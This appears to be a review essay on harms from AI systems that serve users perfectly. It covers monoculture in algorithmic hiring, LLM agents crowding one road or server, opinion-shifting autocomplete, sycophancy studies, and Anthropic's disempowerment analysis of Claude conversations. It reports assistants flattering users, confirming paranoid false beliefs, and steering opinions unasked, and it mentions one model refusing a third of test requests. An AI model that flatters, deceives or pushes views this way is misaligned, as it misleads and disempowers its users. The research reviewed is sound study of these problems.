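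The limit cannot be any lower. Suppose only two people in a huge pool have any value as hires, one slightly more than the other. One shared ranking always puts the better person first and everyone else in random order. Another puts both near the top, in random places. Every firm prefers the first ranking, so together they almost always hire only one of the two, when they would have found both by using the second.

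The bound assumes that no hire has negative value. It also assumes that, for any two applicants and with everyone else's place on the list fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one higher as lower. Most standard models of ranking errors meet this condition, but a biased ranking may not. If the right order is only guaranteed to be 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

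1 + 1/(1 − δ)²,

or about 2.6 when δ is 0.2. With completely arbitrary rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. And if a bad hire can cost a firm more than she brings in, as Kleinberg and Raghavan allow, monoculture can turn a positive total into a negative one.

Kleinberg and colleagues consider their answer "rather reassuring". It is for employers, who would lose half the total only in a contrived worst case. But the total measures what firms gain from their hires and leaves out what happens to the people they turn down.

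### Rejection by everyone

Someone who applies for ten jobs can bear nine rejections much more easily than ten. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenization for the extent to which the same people, or the same groups, get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. For individuals, they measure it as

H = (share of people who fail everywhere) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

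where f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. A failure can be a wrong decision or simply a rejection. If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, 12.5 percent of people fail everywhere and H is 1. If the three employers agree about everyone, 50 percent fail everywhere and H is 4.

The researchers expected shared components to raise H. To test this, they trained models on credit and census records to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same population. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though not in every test. Both sets of models had nearly identical error rates, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals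 than for racial groups, so an audit that compares groups can miss it.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on joint errors. On photographs of celebrities, models built on the shared model CLIP made fewer joint errors than models trained from scratch, although the researchers had predicted more. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from picking up quirks of the small set of photographs. For both images and text, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged shared model produced more joint errors than retraining the whole model.

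Whether models trained on the same data all fail the same person depends on what causes the error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two causes. If a model misjudges someone because of chance in the training process, a developer can train several versions on the same data, and they are unlikely to all misjudge that person. If the data include nobody like that person, training more versions won't help. A random sample of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, and every model that learns from it may then reject the group's qualified members. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes a sample of about 460 people.

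A perfect AI would not make any of these mistakes. Real hiring is harder to judge because a rejection need not be a mistake. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model then either recommended them for the position or did not. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations, which is more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

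The vendor reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her with many employers. But employers using separate methods would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. In that study, applicants failed everywhere they applied about as often as they would if each company decided independently. Those applicants were fictitious, though, and may have differed from one another less than real ones do. In the simulation, every real applicant would have received at least one recommendation if she had applied everywhere.

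Language models may produce more agreement. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose which of two invented applicants to interview. With the base versions, which had only been through the first stage of training, 5.6 percent of applicants were rejected across the models, compared with 17.3 percent with the finished versions. The later training had made the models better at matching skills and experience to the job, and models that judge better agree more often. But it had also made them less likely to choose older applicants. Exclusion ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across groups defined by age, race and gender.

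An employer who asks for the best-qualified applicant has not asked for age discrimination, so an AI that did exactly what the employer asked would not exclude people for their age. Exclusion for other reasons could even grow, because if ten employers want the same qualities and ten perfect models measure them correctly, all ten employers will prefer and reject the same applicants.

### A fixed number of jobs

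Whether this makes anyone worse off depends partly on how many jobs there are. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, although Raghavan helped prove the original theorem. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, someone rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favorite, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice.

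Separate rankings can also keep excluding the same person. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person. One ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cleo third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order. Ana and Cleo get the jobs, and Ben misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the following year, Ben misses out again. If the firms shared a ranking, a change in who came last would always change who missed out.

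The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both studies by Bommasani and colleagues, cares about more than the final number of jobs. She argues that people rejected by every algorithm could reasonably object if an alternative with few drawbacks, such as some randomness in screening, would let more of them reach a human reviewer. Hedden and Raghavan answer that reaching a reviewer is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. They compare applicants to sports teams that miss the playoffs but had a chance at the title when the season began.

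Their argument about numbers is sound as long as the number of places is fixed. They acknowledge that vacancies may stay open for longer if firms all pursue the same few people. Some opportunities have no fixed number of winners, since every film jury could give its prize to the same actor. The argument also doesn't settle who should miss out. A shared ranking makes a person's prospects everywhere depend on a single estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, no other firm's judgment can correct it.

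### Pooling many estimates

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms that share a ranking rely on one opinion, while two firms with separate lists have two independent opinions between them. A vendor could instead build a shared ranking from many opinions. Suppose 25 firms each estimate an applicant's value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The average of their estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5/√25, or 0.1, and every firm could use that average.

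Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 applicants, with different numbers of firms. The pooled ranking produced the best hires every time. Separate rankings came close behind, and a shared ranking no more accurate than any single firm's came last. Separate rankings do well because an applicant needs only one firm to notice her. In a model by Peng and Garg, firms that rank applicants separately become almost certain to hire only the best people as the number of firms grows, provided very large errors are rare. If very large errors are common, the firms do no better than guessing, because the highest scores go to the people a firm has overrated most.

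Real firms make correlated errors, so they have less to gain from deciding separately than these models imply. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. Managers who share these biases would not correct one another's errors.

However, a vendor can average the firms' judgments only after the firms have made them, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. If managers stop forming opinions because the pooled ranking is so good, the vendor will soon have nothing new to pool. Shared knowledge has the same weakness, because it also depends on people working things out for themselves.

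Hedden and Raghavan take an objection about experimentation more seriously. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a platform may rate her as weak and stop showing her, so it gets no further data that could correct the error. Separate platforms are less likely to all make the same mistake about her. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, when any number of people can choose the same option, a single shared system is more likely than several separate ones to misidentify the better of two options over a long enough period.

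Hiring forces some experimentation, because only one firm can have the top candidate. Even so, in simulations with 100 workers and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems made better hires than an ordinary shared one and learned more about which workers were good. A pooled system made better hires than either and learned roughly as much as the separate ones.

Large platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results that look less promising. An assistant that did exactly what each user asked could not do that, because someone who asks for the best car doesn't want one that is probably worse so that later buyers can learn from her experience. People whose tastes differ, or who ignore recommendations, do some of this experimenting without meaning to.

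### Fifty drivers with the same model

Agents that run on the same model can also get in each other's way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. This split lasts if drivers reach it, unlike the best split in Pigou's example, because nobody gains by switching.

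| Daily message to the agents | Typical mean travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 minutes |

With no message, almost all the agents changed roads every morning, and the traffic jam moved with them. With the tip alone, they split almost evenly. With the one-sentence warning, about 96 percent of them took the same road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. When the researchers extended these runs to 100 days, the jam never cleared.

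With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed 26.4 minutes, saving its user about 69 minutes. The agents therefore also failed their individual users. If every agent had done exactly what its user wanted and found the fastest route given what the others did, the jam would not have persisted and the average trip would have taken 60 minutes.

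Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

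The effect varied widely between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes, which fell to between 70 and 75 when it could reason before choosing. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, jammed one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

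More reasoning can't fully solve the problem if all the agents reason alike. If they always draw the same conclusion from the same information, they will all choose the same road and make it the slower one. To serve their users, they have to differ in some way. Even if each agent chose by flipping a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

### Different numbers for identical agents

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), the same researchers tested one way to make agents differ. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so at most eight of the nine agents could succeed. All the agents saw a record showing that server A was working again after being down.

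Four of the five models tested then sent nearly every job to A, which completed six while B stood idle. These agents were failing their users too, because a job had a two-in-three chance of being finished at A and would certainly have been finished at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed an average of 4.88.

The researchers then gave each agent a private random number, without saying what it was for. Completed jobs rose from 6.00 to 7.38 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 with Gemini. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent almost everything to A, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests, which makes its result hard to interpret. In a further test, the numbers helped only when they differed within a group. When all nine agents got the same number, Sol completed 5.12 jobs and Gemini 5.50. With different numbers, both completed 7.25,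 although the overall share of jobs sent to A hardly changed.

Some of the loss would remain even if every agent served its user as well as it could. If the agents knew how many jobs were left but nothing distinguished one agent from another, each would do best to choose A with a probability of 0.81, and they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. So of the two jobs lost when everyone chose A, about 1.3 were lost because agents failed their users, and the other 0.7 because the agents didn't coordinate, which no single user's instruction could make them do.

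Rising prices can spread out some of the choices that shared models concentrate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 agents that each chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favored the same company, which received up to 76 percent of requests. Its trucks filled up and its price rose, which pushed agents toward its competitors, including newcomers with no ratings. Showing the agents how much capacity each company had left reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. Mixing models from the three vendors made no clear difference.

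## How assistants change what users believe and want

Employers and shippers usually know what they want before they consult an AI, but someone who asks an assistant about a family quarrel or a political question may not. The assistant's answer can affect what she ends up believing and wanting.

Suppose a woman is arguing with her brother over who should look after their mother. She asks an assistant to help her write a message, accepts its suggestion "you have never pulled your weight", and comes to believe it. Or she asks whether she was right, and it agrees. She may ask what she owes her brother and adopt the answer as her own. If the assistant remembers how angry she was in March, it may still treat him as an opponent in October, when she might otherwise have forgiven him.

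Researchers have run experiments on what happens when assistants suggest wording or agree with users. The evidence on users handing value judgments over to assistants comes from records of real conversations, and the concern about assistants with memory rests mostly on a mathematical model.

### Suggested words that become opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

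*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) extended this to topics such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Opinions in the control groups did not shift. People who saw biased suggestions moved about half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to a short summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most of them did not notice the bias or the change in their own views.

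Scientific American reports that people's views shifted even when they used none of the suggested text. The arguments alone don't explain the whole effect, because people who read the same arguments as a plain list shifted less, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, offers a possible reason. Writers start to judge and elaborate on the assistant's suggestions instead of searching their memories for something to say. The woman might have remembered that her brother phones their mother every Sunday, but a suggested sentence about his missed visits gives her something else to think about.

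These assistants pushed a view that the writers had not asked for. A perfectly obedient assistant would not have done that, but it would still have influenced the writers somewhat, because any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. *Reactive Writers* makes this point about systems that try to stay neutral.

An AI's choice of what to write matters most when the user supplies little. If it knows only how strongly someone supports a policy, it has to come up with the reasons itself. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, and an AI then wrote a paragraph for them based on a rating, some bullet points or a paragraph of their own. The researchers asked them to edit the AI's text until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time,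 and usually very little. Even when the AI had only a rating to work from, they changed its text less than 30 percent of the time. Participants who left the text alone may have agreed with all of it, but some may have endorsed reasons they had never considered.

### Agreement that hardens a view

The best-known experiments on flattery are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behavior 51 percent of the time. Newer models may do so less often.

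They then tested how such answers affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In a third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after endorsement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

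| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read endorsement. Neither the reply's tone nor its label significantly affected how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

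Cheng and colleagues compared praise with criticism, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattered group did not blame the other person more and was no worse at taking that person's perspective. This weakens the case against flattery somewhat, but the two teams asked different questions. Cheng and colleagues also considered a neutral reply and found that people often read it as agreement. If so, a neutral AI may harden a view almost as much as a flattering one.

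An AI that agrees with users may harm them by ending their search for other opinions. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their minds in 33 percent of trials when the AI disagreed, but in only 0.3 percent when it agreed. The AI was biased, so changing their minds did not always help them, but someone who hears only agreement has little reason to reconsider. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort.

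Ibrahim and colleagues looked for longer-term effects by assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship. At the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. Their preference for taking problems to friends and family over the AI was also 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's. Both differences are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow.

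"Dependence" is a strong word for these findings. Cheng and colleagues measured it by asking people whether they would return to the AI with similar questions, and flattery raised their stated willingness by 13 percent. But people can be willing to return to a good service without depending on it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots found no proof of true attachment or behavioral addiction.

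If a woman asks whether she treated her brother unfairly, an assistant that gives her undeserved reassurance is not doing what she asked. The same is true if it falsely praises a poem when the poet wanted an honest opinion. However, many people may prefer reassurance. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful. Choosing an AI because of how it feels to use does not amount to asking it for flattery.

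Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that an AI could make friendship seem like hard work even if it doesn't flatter users. An assistant that works exactly as intended might have this effect just by remembering everything and never needing an explanation.

### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand over their judgment, covering 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It introduces the term "situational disempowerment" for the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

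Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might give her the facts but pressure her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values but, being busy, ask the AI to draft a public comment and submit one that misstates her position.

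Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing wishes. They count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values. Under their definition, taking someone else's advice is not disempowerment in itself.

One Claude model screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. Another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of conversations.

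| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Most common mechanism | Moderate or severe cases analyzed | Signs of actual harm, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms that intelligence agencies are following the user | Flattering agreement | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments that are not the user's own | The AI declares a partner "toxic" and says the user must leave | Verdicts on people's character | 7,883 | None found |
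| Actions that do not fit the user's values | The AI writes every message in a courtship | Complete scripts | 13,172 | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

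### Why potential is not harm

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone, because a transcript seldom shows what she values or what she did next. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with seeing a doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her illness, so the potential for disempowerment is high. But a good doctor uses that position to give the patient what the patient considers best for herself. Likewise, a message scripted by an assistant can express exactly what its sender feels but could not put into words.

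The researchers looked for signs of actual harm in the conversations themselves. Some users acted on false beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Others sent messages the AI had drafted and came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition."

The resulting figures are probably too low. Many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot. People with false beliefs don't know they have them, and most of those who had adopted one still held it at the end of the conversation. Regret is also an imperfect sign, because a man may disown a sincere love letter when it gets no reply.

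There is also evidence outside the transcripts that people act on AI recommendations. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. This makes the potential for harm more serious, though following the advice is harmful only if it is wrong for the person.

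### Users who get what they ask for

Most of the false beliefs would disappear if the AI did exactly what each user asked. People who asked "am I crazy?" wanted to know whether someone was following them, and Claude sometimes answered with words like "CONFIRMED". An AI that answered the question properly would have told them how weak the evidence was.

The value judgments are harder to classify because users almost always asked for them. "Is he a narcissist?" is partly a question of fact, and a confident answer based on one partner's account is an error. "Should I leave him?" also depends on how much the user values loyalty, passion or peace and quiet. An AI could answer directly and weigh these sensibly, but it would be using its own weights instead of hers. In one test, Sharma and colleagues counted a direct answer to such a question as disempowering, and preferred that the AI refuse, ask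 for consent or turn the question back to the user's own values. By that standard, an AI can disempower a user by doing what she asks. But a person who asks a wise friend for a straight answer would find it tiresome to get only questions back, and she may still reject the answer after hearing it.

Scripting romantic messages is the clearest case of an AI doing exactly what the user asks. Some users asked what to say at every step of a romance, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. A perfect AI would write better messages, so fewer would end in rejection. But the messages would not be the sender's own if he never told the AI what he felt, and he might never work out what he felt. The woman who receives the messages never asked the AI for anything, but she also has an interest in knowing whose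 charm she is responding to.

In the groups that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, moderate or severe potential for users to act in ways that don't fit their values was more common than the same level of potential for false beliefs. Much of this potential would remain even if assistants did exactly what users asked. How much of it causes harm is unknown, since many of the scripts were for job applications, and few people mind if those don't sound like them.

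### Rising rates and high ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes between late 2024 and late 2025 in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic keeps these conversations longer than unrated ones. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent.

The rise in disempowerment rates has several possible explanations. People were talking to Claude more about personal matters, but the rates also rose within those subjects, so the change of topic can't explain the whole rise. The rise began soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, and a change caused only by new models should have been more sudden. Users may have grown more comfortable revealing their problems. The mix of people who give ratings may also have changed, because fewer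 people complain about broken code as models make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. The data can't separate these explanations, and they don't show that disempowerment became more common among users in general.

For each of the three kinds, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that was not their own. The low ratings are partly due to the researchers counting expressions of regret among those signs.

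Developers use people's preferences to train models. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward agreement when they rate an answer. If so, training on ratings makes the AI less likely to do what people say they want. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common such answers were. The scoring therefore did not protect users from these answers, although it had not fully copied users' preferences.

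### An assistant that remembers an earlier self

Personalization usually saves trouble, since nobody wants to explain a nut allergy every time she asks for a recipe. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how it could also hold people back. Let V be a person's values, M the assistant's picture of them, and E the values that would suit her present circumstances. Without the influence of other people and chance, which the full model includes, the values in the next period are

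M′ = M + λ(V − M)

V′ = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V).

Here λ measures how fast the assistant updates its picture, α how strongly its help pulls her toward that picture, and w how quickly she learns from experience. If her circumstances keep changing at a steady pace, the assistant trails her by 1/λ periods, and she trails her circumstances by

(1/w) · (1 + α/λ)

periods. Suppose a period is a month and w is 0.2. Without an assistant, she is five months behind. With an α of 0.3 and a slow assistant whose λ is 0.1, she is 20 months behind. If the assistant updates fully every month, so that λ is 1, the delay is only six and a half months.

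In the model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their current values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A person's values and the assistant that matches them can therefore both become outdated without her losing confidence in the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

These numbers are invented, and the model assumes the pull α, which would take an experiment to measure. It also treats some values as right for the circumstances, which is debatable. Under a government that punishes dissent, the values that make life easiest may be shameful, and an assistant that helped someone keep her old ones would be doing her a service. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

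In the example, most of the extra delay is a malfunction caused by the assistant's outdated picture of its user. An assistant that knew the woman had calmed down by October would stop treating her brother as an opponent. But even an up-to-date assistant can keep someone from changing. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people, and they add that anchoring someone to her current values may prevent such experiences. A reader who always asks for novels she is sure to like, and gets them, may never open the one that would have changed her taste, and she has no way of noticing what she missed.

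### Telling learning from manipulation

A good assistant will sometimes change users' minds. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that societies shape people's preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children value fairness, and health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. People also ask for such changes themselves, such as help to enjoy running. Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI's influence is acceptable if the person's values stay coherent, the person endorses the change on reflection, and the change rests on sound knowledge and does not come from manipulation.

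A user's endorsement of a change is hard to use as a test because the change may affect how they judge it. Most of the Claude users who adopted false beliefs would have endorsed them. Requiring the earlier self's approval instead is too strict, since many teenagers would reject the tastes they will have at 40. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together. But someone has to choose the weights, and an assistant can influence what the future self will value.

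In the autocomplete experiments, neither warning participants about the AI's influence beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. They may have accepted their new views on reflection, or they may have been unable to give them up.

A better test is whether the method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. Jakesch and colleagues set their assistant to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad, and it influenced people in both cases. People whose views changed because of a setting a researcher picked have not learned anything about social media. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If the conversations worked because the evidence was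 good, the participants learned something. But if an AI could instill a conspiracy theory just as easily, they ended up nearer the truth by luck.

This test works less well for values, where there may be no fact to get right. Sharma and colleagues think each person has to discover her own values, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering her if it substitutes its judgment for hers. Kazeev and Phan propose a more modest rule, that an AI must not deceive people, whether to please them or for their own good. This rule would forbid an assistant from inventing an apology from the brother to end the quarrel, but it would not settle whether to mention his missed visits or his Sunday phone calls, since both are true. An assistant could mention both, or ask the woman what she hopes the message will achieve. But if she asks only for a sharper message, an obedient assistant will write it without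 doing either.

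## How people lose the practice of deciding together

The woman could also have called her brother, and they could have worked out together how to look after their mother. Collective deliberation is the same thing on a larger scale, where people exchange reasons before making a shared decision. They do this face to face in town meetings and juries, and in writing through courts, public consultations and scientific archives. Assistants that serve every user perfectly could still weaken this practice. People may consult assistants instead of one another or use them to send institutions more than anyone can read, and institutions may no longer need people much.

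### What a meeting adds to a vote

Suppose a town votes on whether to close its main street to cars. Every resident asks an assistant how the plan would affect her and gets a correct answer. Sixty percent would gain, so they vote yes and outvote the shopkeepers, who would lose their deliveries. At a meeting, a baker might have mentioned that his deliveries all come before nine, and a parent might have said that she worries about traffic only in the afternoon. Closing the street from noon would have suited almost everyone, but without a meeting nobody knew both facts, so nobody asked an assistant about that plan.

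People at a meeting can also check each other's claims. If the baker exaggerates, the grocer next door can correct him. Those who lose the vote have at least heard the other side's reasons and had an answer to their own, which may make them more willing to accept the result. Governments depend on such acceptance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that even keeping order and collecting taxes rely on most people complying voluntarily. And if the new rule works badly, the residents know who argued for it and why, so they know how to challenge it.

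In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) asks what people would still need to be able to do if AI flawlessly carried out every task once someone had specified it. Yao lists five abilities: setting goals, giving reasons, contesting decisions, refusing or revising an arrangement, and taking part in shared practices. Losing these abilities, which Yao calls "capacity dissolution", is different from ordinary deskilling. A public agency may still employ experts, offer a formal appeal and send out clear, correct letters. But if an applicant can't reach anyone able to explain the reason for a rule, she has no way to argue with it.

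Delegation alone does not cause people to lose the practice of deciding together. Voters delegate lawmaking to representatives and can still criticize and replace them, because journalism, courts and opposition parties keep those abilities in use. Yao's argument is conceptual and does not measure whether AI is causing such a loss. Yao also does not treat human involvement as good in itself, since people can be biased, tired or badly informed. Meetings often favor people who have free time and speak loudly.

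### Asking an assistant instead of the neighbors

A resident can ask an AI assistant about a street plan at any hour and get all her questions answered. If she then skips the meeting about the plan, she loses little, but her neighbors don't hear her questions and objections.

Attendance can also collapse after one person stops coming. Suppose 50 people usually attend a meeting. The keenest would come even if nobody else did, the next would come if at least one other person did, and so on up to someone who comes only if all 49 others do. If the keenest person decides that her AI assistant is enough and stays home, the least keen person stays home too, then the next least keen, until nobody comes, even though the other 49 would all have preferred to keep meeting. In a real town, people's minimums would not be so evenly spaced, and the decline would probably stop before everyone left.

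In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI isolates people, erodes expertise and short-circuits decisions. They say institutions such as universities and the press can adapt because the people inside them work together, hear other views and feel able to challenge how things are done. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey mostly blame AI that works exactly as intended, so their argument would largely hold even if AI did exactly what each user asked.

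There is little evidence that AI makes people lose the practice of deciding together. Programmers did largely stop asking one another questions on Stack Overflow, but fixing a bug rarely requires anyone else's agreement. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people who discussed personal problems with a flattering AI spent no less time with others. Neither finding concerns public decisions, where the loss would matter most.

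### Channels built for human effort

Assistants can also help people take part in public decisions by explaining the rules and drafting their letters, but someone has to read those letters. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service.

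Researchers searched 12 countries and examined 2,288 candidate services. In 84 cases, an official or another reputable source attributed a surge to AI. In nearly all of these, people used a chatbot to write text and then submitted it themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and they received some letters of more than 4,000 pages. This method can't show how much of any surge AI caused, and some surges began before ChatGPT existed.

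A modest increase in applications can cause long delays. An office that can read 500 applications a week and receives 400 has time to spare. If AI raises the number it receives to 600, a backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year, a new applicant waits more than ten weeks, even if every application is honest and well written.

Many of the new applicants have a right to apply. Difficult forms discourage people who are entitled to help, and some governments tolerate or maintain the difficulty because it keeps demand down. The British pensions department bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If an assistant helps a widow claim a benefit she had never heard of, the office's extra work comes from paying her what the state had already promised.

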